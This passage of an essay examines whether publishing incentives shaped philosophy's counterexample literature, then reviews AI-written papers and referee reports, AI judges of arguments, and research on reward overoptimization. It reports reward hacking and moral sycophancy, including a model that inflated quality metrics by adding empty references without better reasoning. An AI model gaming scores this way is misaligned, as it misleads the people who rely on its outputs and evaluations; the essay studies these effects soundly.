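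Later developments support the objection, though. *6.6 Gettier* identifies a group of 103 articles, and those it lists as most typical date from 1963 to 1985. The group makes up about 0.3 per cent of the articles Weatherson analysed, although his twelve journals don't include *Philosophical Studies*, which also published on knowledge. According to *2.74 Knowledge*, Gettier cases took up a large part of epistemology until sometime in the 1980s, but never as much of philosophy as many people think. Articles on knowledge in general peaked in 2005. So as competition for jobs increased, epistemologists wrote more about knowledge but devoted a smaller share of their work to Gettier cases.

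John Greco's paper *Post-Gettier Epistemology* (not the Cambridge chapter of the same name) attributes the change to method. Epistemologists had mainly tried to make their theories fit their judgments about cases. Later they also wanted theories to explain things such as why knowledge is valuable and how it relates to action. If pressure to publish drove the cycle of counterexample and repair, it is surprising that epistemologists broadened their aims as the pressure grew.

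A critic can reply that the cycle moved to other subjects, such as the definition of harm. Weatherson's method can't test this, because it tracks vocabulary rather than the form of an argument. He warns in *1.9 Strengths and Weaknesses* that if philosophers all began to discuss "worries" and "accounts" instead of objections and theories, the computer would classify their work as a new subject.

The cycle is also older than Gettier. Weatherson's computer analysis found a distinct topic made up largely of attempts to save the logical positivists' test of meaning, in what he calls the "one patch per puncture" period. In 1936 Ayer proposed, roughly, that a statement is meaningful if it can be combined with other premises to imply an observation that those premises don't imply by themselves. But any statement passes this test. In Ayer's own example, "the Absolute is lazy" passes if we add the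 premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", because together they imply that this is white. Ayer added further conditions in 1946, and the logician Alonzo Church refuted the new version in 1949.

### Why Gettier published his paper

Pressure to publish existed in the early 1960s, and Gettier felt it. David Edmonds interviewed him for the paper's fiftieth anniversary and reported in *A truth should suffice* (2013) that Gettier wanted tenure at Wayne State University, had published nothing and was under intense pressure to do so. Gettier, who did get tenure, told Edmonds that until he decided to do it, sending a journal "nothing but a counterexample" had been unthinkable to him.

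In *Remembrance*, Justin Dealy, who met Gettier as a student at the University of Massachusetts, recalls asking him about the legend that Gettier had needed a publication and pulled the paper out of a desk drawer full of unpublished work. Gettier smiled and said, "It was a filing cabinet." He added that trying to come up with counterexamples was all they ever did at Wayne.

If these recollections are accurate, the pressure explains why Gettier submitted the paper but not why he had the idea. He and his colleagues were already looking for counterexamples, most of which probably never reached a journal. *Analysis* doesn't seem to have encouraged him to keep the paper so short either. Bob Sleigh, Gettier's colleague for more than forty years, writes in *Remembrance* that Gettier first sent the journal the definition, the counterexamples and little else. *Analysis* accepted the paper on condition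 that he expand it, which he did reluctantly.

The story is awkward for both sides. Critics can say that the most famous paper in the literature exists because of a tenure requirement. But even people who dislike the rest of the literature usually admire that paper, and without the requirement it might have gone unpublished.

### Other explanations

Philosophers may instead write counterexamples because their teachers trained them to. Indiana University's memorial book for George Nakhnikian, who chaired the Wayne State department, describes that department's strong ties with Brown University, where Chisholm taught. Nakhnikian hired Sleigh and Keith Lehrer, who both had PhDs from Brown. Chisholm had proposed one of the definitions Gettier attacked, and Chisholm's department trained Lehrer, who refuted Clark's repair and helped devise another. Training can explain how a method passes from one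 group to the next, but it leaves open why this method caught on. It is also compatible with Smaldino and McElreath's explanation, which requires something like it.

Perhaps looking for counterexamples caught on because it is fun. Sleigh recalls that he, Gettier and Plantinga met almost daily to work on problems, and that each of them greatly enjoyed it. Finding a counterexample is a tractable task with a definite result, which is rare in philosophy. Gettier kept working through puzzles over coffee for decades, long after he stopped publishing. The rewards for publication don't easily explain his habits, though he was probably unusual.

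The pattern may also arise because the subject is difficult. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus seems to think that justice consists of telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. Socrates asks whether one should return weapons to a friend who has gone mad, and the search for a better definition begins. The speakers were under no pressure to publish, but anyone who wants an exact definition of an everyday concept is likely to find cases that don't fit it, and repairing the definition is a natural response.

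Davies and Felappi are mainly concerned about pressure to publish, but one of their remarks supports this explanation. They think philosophers may be less inclined to fill gaps in a debate for the sake of it in areas like the philosophy of cognitive science, where there are always new data to discuss. Philosophers in those areas need publications too, so if Davies and Felappi are right, the subject matter makes a difference that pressure alone can't explain.

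The philosopher Elijah Millgram offers another explanation in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015). He argues that modern societies depend on specialists whose arguments and standards outsiders can't follow, so only fellow specialists can judge their work. Such a group could drift a long way even if nobody in it were chasing a job, because nobody outside it can object. Weatherson's history fits part of this account, since it shows philosophy journals becoming more specialized. But the account fits the early Gettier debate badly, because anyone can understand the story of Smith and the coins. The account is more plausible for the later stages of a long exchange, when even other philosophers have trouble seeing why the dispute matters.

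### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations overlap, but they lead us to expect small repairs in different places:

| Explanation | Where repairs should be most common |
|---|---|
| Career pressure | Among authors who still need a job or tenure |
| Anonymous refereeing | In refereed journals, compared with invited work |
| Training | Among students of people who work by counterexample |
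| Enjoyment | Wherever the puzzles are tractable, including unpublished discussion |
| Difficulty | Wherever people want exact definitions, in any period |
| Specialization | In debates that few outsiders can follow |

To compare periods, researchers could take random papers from, say, 1955, 1975, 1995 and 2015, remove the dates, and ask philosophers to mark the ones that mainly refute or repair a recent claim. They could use the same method to compare refereed journals with invited volumes, or a journal before and after it adopted anonymous review. No such count seems to exist. Weatherson's findings about editors come closest, but they concern the papers' subjects rather than whether the papers refute or repair recent claims.

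No one seems to have compared philosophers' papers before and after tenure, but individual cases suggest that the habit of repairing definitions survives it. Lewis published repairs to his definition of causation in 1986 and 2000, when he had a permanent post at Princeton and was one of the world's most eminent philosophers. Chisholm revised his own definitions so often that the *Philosophical Lexicon*, a joke dictionary edited by Dennett, made his name a verb meaning to make repeated small alterations to a definition or example.

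These cases count against the idea that philosophers write repairs only because they need the publications. But publishing incentives could still have an effect through selection, because people who got their jobs by working in a certain way may keep working that way when they no longer need to.

In October 2026, the philosophers Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen called academic philosophy "generally healthy" in a report for a commission set up at the request of the chancellors of Vanderbilt University and Washington University. Justin Weinberg (2026) explains in *The Vanderbilt Report’s Sub-Report on Philosophy* that the commission was concerned with politicization, meaning scholarship that serves political goals beyond knowledge and understanding. Fine and Rosen assessed only matters relevant to that concern, and the main exception they found was the philosophy of sex and gender. A field could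 be free of political pressure and still reward trivial papers, so their report doesn't settle whether publishing incentives have harmed philosophy.

A proper test of selection would have to include people who left the field. Researchers could collect the early papers of everyone who completed a philosophy PhD in certain years and compare graduates of similar programmes. If those who wrote narrow papers were no more likely to get permanent jobs, then hiring can't have spread the habit in the way Smaldino and McElreath describe.

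## What AI systems have done when referees or judges decide

AI systems now write some of the papers that philosophy journals receive and some of the referee reports on them. Justin Weinberg (2026) mentions examples of both in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*. These cases show what gets past editors and referees, but not what happens when developers train a model to win a judge's approval, since the people submitting AI-written papers presumably use ordinary chatbots not trained on journals' decisions. Finding that out requires training experiments, and the ones described below use AI judges rather than philosophy referees.

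### How much AI text philosophy journals publish

The best estimate so far of how much published philosophy is AI-generated comes from Max Noichl of Utrecht University, who ran an AI-text detector over papers from 2021 onwards in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026). He collected 196 papers from *Philosophers' Imprint*, 372 from *Ergo*, 4,723 from a preprint archive for the philosophy of science, and 29,954 from the PhilPapers archive. In the 11,954 published papers behind his headline figure, the share of text that the detector flagged rose after 2022 and reached about 12 per cent in 2026.

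The detector, MELD, scores each short piece of text by how closely it resembles AI writing and human writing. The user chooses how high a score must be for the text to count as AI writing. Noichl set this threshold so that MELD wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. On its developers' own test set, MELD catches 99.7 per cent of AI texts at that setting. If both rates held for philosophy in 2026, a reading of 12 per cent would mean a true figure of about 11 per cent, so false alarms at that rate can't explain the result.

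Noichl's figure may be too low, because he suspects that MELD does less well than the best commercial detector on text from the newest models. It would be too high if philosophers now use phrases picked up from AI in their own writing, because a false-alarm rate measured on older papers wouldn't account for this.

The word "generated" in his title is also stronger than his method supports. He counted any text that had passed through an AI model, even if the model had only translated or polished it. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) therefore describes the 12 per cent as involving "some AI assistance". An author who asks a chatbot to correct her English may count the same as one who asks it for the whole argument.

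Philosophers don't seem to be unusual in using AI to write. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, reports a working paper that found AI writing in 29 per cent of the American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026. That figure counts any dissertation with some AI writing, so it isn't directly comparable with Noichl's.

### The Philosophy & Public Affairs experiment

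In the summer of 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The listed author is Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong. According to the introduction to his guest post in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student.

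The article mentions Claude in its acknowledgments but not as an author. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), quotes the journal's editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, as explaining that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems to be authors or co-authors. According to Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, the editors wanted to start a debate, partly about whether journals should require more prominent disclosure. Goldstein's post had more than 340 comments by late September. Many critics called the article wordy, complicated and clumsy, and Svensson replies that this problem isn't new in philosophy.

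We can't infer from this that Claude can satisfy unsuspecting referees. The editors had a reason to accept the paper that wouldn't apply to an ordinary submission, and if the referees also knew about Claude, they may have judged the paper as an experiment. Goldstein is also an experienced philosopher who chose the thesis and fixed mistakes, so we don't know how the paper would have done without him. A better test would give referees a mixture of human and AI papers without telling them which were which.

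The journal soon decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the new policy, which associate editor Seth Lazar shared. According to the policy, journals have at least two functions, spreading new knowledge and identifying talented researchers. The policy argues that philosophers have many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to show that they are talented.

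This is unusually frank about treating acceptance as a proxy for talent. A paper by Claude might add as much to philosophy as one by a person, but a hiring committee would learn much less from it about the person who submitted it. Goldstein cares more about the contribution to philosophy. He says he aims to discover new and important truths, and that good use of AI helps people discover more of them. If a journal's main purpose is to publish the best philosophy, the ban makes sense only if AI papers are worse or too numerous to check, whereas a journal that mainly aims to identify talent has reason to ban them even if they are better.

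Other journals already had rules. *Ethics* won't consider papers that an AI has authored or co-authored, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. Authors may use AI-generated text if they say which tools they used and how, but the journal treats it as plagiarism to present that text, or a list of AI-generated objections, as their own. According to *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025), journals agree almost unanimously that an AI can't be an author, because it can't be held accountable.

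### What editors and referees have seen

The AI-written papers that editors talk about are mostly bad. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, Kenny Easwaran wrote that he had suspected about a dozen submissions as an editor and had found only one promising enough to send to a referee. He recognized another only after the referee had written comments. Some set up formal machinery without using it, or left out arguments they had promised. About half claimed that AI can't know things or testify to them because of its built-in limitations.

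Daniel Greco, who has seen suspected AI papers as an editor and referee, said they tend to go on for pages with very little content, and that he had yet to read one he thought was good. Neither he nor Easwaran objects in principle to publishing a good paper by an AI.

Their reports may be accurate but misleading, because editors are most likely to suspect AI when a paper is empty or repetitive and might not suspect a competent AI-written paper. Noichl's results suggest that some AI text gets through, though AI may only have polished much of it. People also disagree about individual cases. One referee, an associate professor, was completely convinced within twenty minutes that a submission was mostly or entirely AI-written, but the editor wasn't.

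Some submissions show little effort to pass review. In Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*, Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, described a batch that made almost no sense and often gave false university affiliations. He suspected that someone was testing the journal's detection systems. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published and later retracted an article that cited nonexistent works, apparently because of undisclosed AI use. In a passage quoted by the Prindle Institute (2026), Schuklenk says that Wiley's automatic reference check would have stopped this article before it reached a referee. Invented references are one of the few defects in a philosophy paper that an editor can check against an independent record.

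Authors can gain by submitting many AI-generated papers, even if the papers are worse and few succeed. The essay *time for slow philosophy* reports that more than 40 per cent of recent submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, were at least partly AI-written. The journal invited revisions of 3.2 per cent of the mostly AI-generated papers, about a third of the usual rate. Suppose an ordinary paper has a 9.6 per cent chance of such an invitation, and an author can produce four mostly AI-generated papers in the time it takes to write one ordinary paper. The four papers would bring 0.128 invitations on average, compared with 0.096 for the ordinary one, and referees would have four times as many papers to read.

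The essay also argues that AI is especially suited to small contributions, such as slightly adjusting an existing problem or finding one more counterexample, which would fit the charge against philosophy. But the papers Easwaran describes make sweeping claims about AI and knowledge, and they fail because the arguments are missing. Perhaps the people who submit them don't know the recent literature well enough to ask for a small contribution, or perhaps editors don't notice the small contributions that AI has written.

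### AI-written referee reports

Some referees have apparently started to use AI too. In April 2026, Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* described the case of an American PhD student whose paper had received two reports. One was detailed and fairly positive and suggested substantial revisions, while the other recommended rejection. The student came to believe that an AI had written the positive one, and a couple of AI detectors flagged it as well. The philosopher Daniel Weltman commented that he was 95 per cent sure he had received an AI-written report himself.

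Publishers mostly forbid reviewers from using AI to assess manuscripts. Oxford Academic doesn't let them upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, and Elsevier doesn't let them use AI even to improve the wording of a report. Taylor & Francis allows AI help only with wording.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that AI referees would be lenient. Another commenter gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, a rough draft that ignored a major literature on its subject. Claude missed the gap, raised a couple of trivial worries and judged the paper publishable after minor revisions. A defender of AI refereeing replied that the commenter had asked for too much at once, and that models do better with narrow tasks, such as checking whether the premises in one section imply its conclusion. That may be right, but Easwaran pointed out that a referee who uses AI to save time is unlikely to write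 careful instructions.

### How well AI models judge philosophical arguments

To train a model to argue well about philosophy, developers would need to score millions of its arguments. Paying experts to do this would be far too expensive, so developers would probably use a judge model. The dataset from Cooper and colleagues gives some idea of how reliable one would be.

The test contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts that each defend a position. The researchers adapted the texts from books, blogs, magazines, students' coursework and other sources, and wrote some themselves. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. To make the test hard, the researchers generated many critiques, had their best AI judges rate them, and selected from those the judges disagreed on. They also kept some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not those ratings were correct.

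Experts then rated each critique from 0 to 1 on how central its target was to the position, how successfully it attacked that target, how much of what it claimed was correct, and how much of it was irrelevant. They also gave an overall score. Rating a short critique took roughly 5 to 15 minutes.

One example concerns the principle that we can't derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The text claims to refute this principle with the following argument:

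1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This plausible objection fails because premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who rejected all of morality could accept it. Three experts gave this critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised it for finding a hidden "ought". Another critique is that the moral claim is hidden in premise 2, since if all her beliefs are true, we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The experts gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

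To compare models, the researchers looked at pairs of critiques of the same position. A model that ranks a pair in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's two scores, so confusing an excellent critique with a terrible one costs much more than confusing two similar ones. These are some of the average penalties:

| Judge | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
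| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

GPT-5, the best model tested, made less than half the weighted error of random guessing. On a different measure, which compares scores directly, GPT-5 was further from the main expert, Emery Cooper, than another expert was (0.208 against 0.139). Newer and larger models generally did better, and every model in the table is now well out of date, so current models may judge about as well as the experts did. Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and it didn't carry over to philosophy.

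The experts agreed more than we might expect from the history of philosophy. Four to six of them rated a set of 52 critiques independently and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. They resolved nearly all the large ones, which were often about what a text meant. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how compelling a thought experiment was. But six people who know each other's work may share assumptions that other philosophers would dispute, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have given different results.

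A high score on this dataset also doesn't show that a model would be safe to use as a reward. The researchers' warning about writing style matters more in training than in testing. A judge that merely recognized the style of the researchers' own long critiques would do well on the test, because style and quality go together there. But a model rewarded by that judge could learn to imitate the style without writing better critiques.

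### Overoptimization when the true score is known

Measuring this effect requires knowing both an answer's true quality and the judge's score for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large scoring model in place of human judgment and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which answers it would score higher. They then optimized answers to score well with a proxy and checked how the large model scored them.

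They optimized in two ways. One was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, which they called best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a model gradually changes to produce answers that score higher. Let d stand for how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's answers (technically, the square root of the KL divergence between them). The gain in true score was then close to

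d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n, and

d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. Roughly, α reflects how much the first steps of optimization help, and β how quickly the proxy's errors take over.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n, the true score rises until d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain there is 1. Picking the best of about 22,000 answers raises d to 3, and the gain falls to 0.75. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so someone who could see only that score wouldn't know when to stop. Larger proxies with more training data allowed greater gains in the true score.

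Developers can combine several scoring models, much as an editor who distrusts one referee can ask several. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that this reduced reward hacking, where a system earns higher scores without giving better answers, but didn't eliminate it, because the scoring models tended to make the same mistakes.

These curves are the clearest evidence for overoptimization, but the "truth" in Gao's experiment was another model's score. Philosophers have no score for arguments that everyone accepts, so they can't plot where the true quality of their arguments stops rising. The best they can do is train a model on the quality of its arguments and then test it on something else that good arguments should improve.

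### Training a model to win moral arguments

Three researchers at Google DeepMind did this in October 2026. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue better about moral dilemmas will also judge them better. They used a small version of Google's Gemma 4, usually called the 4B model because it has about four billion effective parameters. The training worked as follows:

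1. A larger model extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A logic program checked that each dilemma, as the larger model had formalized it, involved two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together. This left 156 dilemmas.
2. The small model received each dilemma with instructions to argue from one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. It wrote eight different answers.
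3. The same model then acted as the judge. It compared every pair of answers for the quality of their arguments, 28 pairs in all, and did so twice with the order reversed. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. The researchers turned the wins and ties into a score for each answer, and subtracted a penalty if the answer was longer than the others in its group.
5. Training made the model more likely to write like the answers that beat the rest of their group. The model went through the dilemmas twice, and the judge changed along with it, since they were the same model.

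The judge seemed reasonably good when the researchers tested it beforehand on 15,000 pairs of short arguments that people had rated. It gave a consistent preference for about two-thirds of the pairs, and in those it chose the argument that people preferred 78.5 per cent of the time, rising to 93 per cent where people's preferences were strongest. The larger model that had extracted the dilemmas, with about 31 billion parameters, agreed with people only slightly more often (80.4 per cent), but it gave a consistent preference far more often.

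After training, the researchers gave the model moral tests that it hadn't trained on:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first result looks like progress. The trained model changed its answer to a dilemma less than half as often when the order of the options changed, and a person who changes her mind for that reason doesn't have a stable view. The model also gave much more direct advice.

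The next two tests used posts by people asking for advice about everyday conflicts. The first measured siding with the storyteller, which the researchers call moral sycophancy. It presented each conflict from both sides, and a sycophantic model would tell both people they were right. The trained model did this almost as often as it had before training. In the second test, it was more likely than before to accept an assumption built into the question. It also did slightly worse at choosing the right moral for the fables from five options.

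The model had therefore become more decisive but no better at judging. Nothing in the training penalized a false premise. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use premises that lead to one, and that the easiest to find are those the user has already supplied.

The improvement in consistency also took little effort. When the researchers showed the untrained model four selected examples of good answers, changing the order changed its verdict only 2.1 per cent of the time. The model also sided with the storyteller much less often (26.8 per cent), but it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of cases. A model can evidently become consistent in several ways, some of which make its advice worse in other respects.

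### What the judge rewarded

The model's style changed in the same way whichever ethical theory it was defending. It wrote "because", "though" and "even if" less often, and "must", "should" and "thus" more often. Early answers tended to give reasons for a claim, while later ones went straight to what a person was obliged to do. Sentences became shorter, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists. Of the features that changed consistently, the judge scored words like "must" and "should" most favourably. When it argued from Kant's ethics, the model used fewer of Kant's terms than before.

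Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, despite the penalty for length. The penalty was based only on comparisons within the same group of eight answers, so it had no effect when all eight grew longer together. The same could happen with philosophers competing for the same journal pages, because no paper looks unusually long if every author adds ten pages of replies to possible objections.

In other respects the writing drifted the opposite way from what critics of philosophy describe. Human referees seem to favour cautious papers that answer objections in advance, but this judge favoured confident verdicts with fewer concessions. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that writers drift towards their judge's taste, but it does not support the more specific idea that they will drift towards small repairs and replies to replies.

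These results are tentative because the researchers trained only one small model, once for each version of the experiment. Two other versions, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, gave similar results and slightly more sycophancy. But no version used a separate, fixed judge, so we can't tell whether the new style came from rewarding good arguments or from letting a model reward itself. A stronger judge might have penalized false premises.

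Nobody checked whether people thought the trained model's arguments were better. They might have been, in which case the experiment would show that a model can argue well and still have poor moral judgment. That is a different failure from a judge that can't recognize a good argument. The experiment also doesn't reproduce the curves from 2022, because its scores only rank answers against others in the same group and don't measure whether the answers improved overall. The score on the fables test, the only test with agreed answers, fell by just three percentage points.

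### A comparison with the sciences

AI-written scientific papers show a similar problem, along with a partial solution. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 390 AI-generated papers, mostly in computer science, with a human paper on a similar problem and looked for six signs that the reasoning didn't hold together. These included tables that no other section mentions, later sections that repeat earlier ones, citations that the paper never relates to other work, and results with no concrete example.

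The six measures together identified the AI paper in 85.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best ordinary AI-text detector tested managed 68.7 per cent, and the better of two automated reviewers 68.5 per cent. For some pairs, the researchers chose only human papers that had been accepted at leading venues, so part of the difference in those pairs may reflect the quality of accepted papers rather than who wrote them.

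The measures seem to track quality to some extent. When Oh and colleagues applied them to papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, those that scored worse tended to get lower ratings from human reviewers. The measures also separated rejected papers from accepted ones better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. They were therefore a reasonable proxy for quality as long as nobody was trying to score well on them.

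The researchers then told an AI model what the measures were and where each paper scored badly, and asked it to revise the papers. The scores improved, sometimes beyond the average for human papers, but the reasoning often didn't. One paper had a sentence that repeated its abstract, and the model removed the repetition and four citations along with it. Another paper never referred to one of its tables, so the model filled the conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which supported no particular claim. Unlike the DeepMind model, this one didn't need training on the measures to raise scores this way, only to know what they were.

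A процedure in which a second model checked every change against the original paper, the experimental results and the code, and reversed any change they didn't support, worked better. The revised papers kept their citations, and the paper with the neglected table gained a single reference to it, where the table supported a claim. The gap between AI and human papers was 63 per cent smaller than with the best method that used only general instructions to improve the paper. Oh and colleagues measured that gap with the same six measures, so human ratings of the revised papers would be a stronger test.

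The second model could do this because a scientific paper is based on records that don't depend on what the paper claims. A philosophy paper has fewer such records. A program can check whether its references exist, whether it quotes an opponent correctly and, if the argument is formal enough, whether the conclusion follows. But if a revised paper claims that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, the program has no results file to compare the claim with.

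## What the human precedent predicts for AI

Some people expect AI systems to go wrong in the way that critics think philosophers have. Their inference has three premises:

1. Judges who resemble journal referees will score AI philosophy, and developers will train or select systems to get high scores.
2. These judges will sometimes approve of work that contributes little to progress, as referees do.
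3. Harder optimization will widen the gap between approval and progress.

The conclusion is that AI philosophy will please its judges more and more while helping everyone else much less than its scores suggest.

An AI model could learn to chase approval even if human philosophers don't. Nobody has shown that publishing incentives caused the long series of repairs to the definition of knowledge, and the dates are evidence against it. But we know that training pushes a model towards whatever scored well. Philosophers might write replies to replies because they enjoy it, and a model could still learn to write them because a judge rewards them. The human case is useful mainly as evidence of what expert judges of philosophy tend to like.

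### Who will do the judging

Developers don't seem to have tried this kind of training at scale. Strohmaier (2026) notes in *AI for Philosophy* that today's systems aren't specialized for philosophical innovation. If developers did try, experts couldn't do all the scoring. At ten minutes per critique, about what Cooper and colleagues spent on short ones, scoring a million critiques would take one person more than eighty working years. AI judges that imitate experts would be the obvious substitute, so the premise about judges is plausible.

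One proposal avoids such judges altogether. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog (the pen name of Matthew Adelstein), describes a plan by Carl Shulman to build several AI systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simplicity. Developers would see which system does best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust its answers about philosophy. Adelstein considers this arguably the most promising plan, but he admits that good reasoning about ethics may also require the right starting intuitions, which success in forecasting wouldn't guarantee.

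The plan is more attractive if philosophy resembles other subjects. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes Williamson's view that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. The evidence from AI models is mixed. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, models with greater general ability tended to judge philosophical arguments better, which suggests that some skills carry over. But the long reasoning that models learn from mathematics and programming didn't seem to help.

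### What judges can judge well

The gap between approval and progress depends on what the judges score. Cooper and colleagues' own ratings support their thesis that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. Raters of one critique disagreed about whether its conclusion was true but ended up largely agreeing about how strong the critique was. Cooper and colleagues also point out that philosophers have settled few of the big debates, yet people on both sides often recognize the same arguments as important.

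The raters' personal views still had some influence on the scores. If a critique relied on an imaginary case, their own intuitions about the case affected its score. They also disagreed about how much background knowledge to assume. For example, one text in the dataset argues that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic can reply that the choice harms nobody, since a different embryo would have become a different child. Many people find this reply convincing at first, but philosophers know serious objections to the view behind it, so the score depends on whether the rater considers those objections. Referees face the same problem whenever a paper relies on a controversial assumption.

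A more serious limitation is that a good argument can be about something unimportant. Cooper and colleagues rated how well a critique attacked a position, but not whether the position was worth discussing. A model that learned to score well on their scale might write excellent criticisms of unimportant positions, which is close to what Dennett meant by chmess.

They also hold that evaluating arguments helps us make progress on conclusions. The Gettier literature fits this second thesis poorly. Many of its counterexamples would deserve high marks because they were clear and correct and refuted the definitions they targeted, but after sixty years philosophers still don't agree on a definition of knowledge. Good judges of individual arguments could therefore reward a long series of good arguments that doesn't reach an answer.

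### What harder optimization does

The simple model of journal selection shows why more optimization isn't always harmful. Suppose again that quality and scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5. An author who writes 20 drafts and submits the one the judge likes best can expect a score 1.87 standard deviations above average and quality 0.93 above. If a machine writes 10,000 drafts, the highest-scoring one will on average score 3.85 above, with quality 1.93 above. The gap between score and quality doubles, as the third premise implies, but so does the improvement in quality, so someone who wants good philosophy would still be better off with the machine's draft.

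Suppose also that one draft in a thousand contains a worthless argument that the judge mistakes for a brilliant one and scores above everything else. The chance that such an argument wins is 2 per cent with 20 drafts and more than 99.9 per cent with 10,000. So a judge could be adequate for human authors, who write only a few drafts, but useless for selecting the best of a machine's many drafts.

AI judges had blind spots in 2025, when Claude Opus 4 praised a critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument that the experts considered worthless. Current models may make fewer such mistakes, but a system that searches through enough drafts can still find one that the judge wrongly praises.

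### Why mathematics is different

Mathematicians can let a machine make any number of attempts at a proof, because a program can check each one. If the machine writes its proofs in the Lean language, a computer checks every step and rejects any proof with a faulty one.

Lean rejects a faulty proof no matter how polished its style or famous its author, and no referee has to read the proof line by line. If a model produces thousands of bad proofs before it finds a good one, the bad ones waste computing time but don't make anyone more likely to accept a false result.

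Strohmaier's two examples of AI ingenuity come from mathematics. A model disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry, and an AI system found a new way to multiply matrices, which anyone can check by working through the algebra. He says there is still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

Lean can't do the same for philosophy, even after someone translates an argument into it. It could confirm that the conclusion of the Aunt Dahlia argument follows from the premises, but everyone already agrees that it does. The dispute is over whether the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, is purely factual. Formalizing an argument can reveal a hidden assumption or a faulty step, but people still have to decide whether the premises are true and whether the formal version means what the original did.

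Mathematicians also can't rely on a proof checker to decide which theorems are worth proving. In a comment on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Kenny Easwaran said he had heard that AI proofs contain fewer ideas that other mathematicians can reuse, though he didn't know whether this was accurate or how long it would stay true. If it is accurate, AI might use up the existing conjectures without adding many new ideas. Mathematics could therefore drift too, towards correct proofs from which mathematicians learn little.

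### Four predictions

If the inference is right, optimizing AI systems for the approval of philosophical judges should have effects that researchers can look for:

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| More papers make small repairs to recent claims | Blind readers find no more such papers after training than before |
| Models choose problems that judges can score easily | Trained models with a free choice of topic pick hard-to-score problems as often as untrained ones |
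| Papers become skilled at answering the judge's objections in advance | Trained models answer no more of the judge's usual objections, or do equally well against critics with quite different ones |
| Models rarely abandon a project | Trained models give up hopeless theses as often as untrained ones |

The evidence on small repairs is mixed. Strohmaier says that AI models tend to dwell on "rather technical, minor points", but nobody has trained the models he describes to please philosophy referees, so the habit must have come from somewhere else. The submissions that Easwaran suspected were written by AI often made sweeping claims, and the judge in the DeepMind experiment preferred confident verdicts. Whether a model drifts toward small repairs or sweeping claims will probably depend on its judge, and the prediction of small repairs assumes that the judge's tastes resemble a referee's.

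The prediction about choice of problems is more likely to be right, since even an optimist expects something like it. Strohmaier thinks decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics are among the most promising areas for AI because tools can verify some of the work there. A move towards those areas wouldn't be bad in itself, and it would support the critics only if questions such as what makes a life go well lost attention because they are harder to score.

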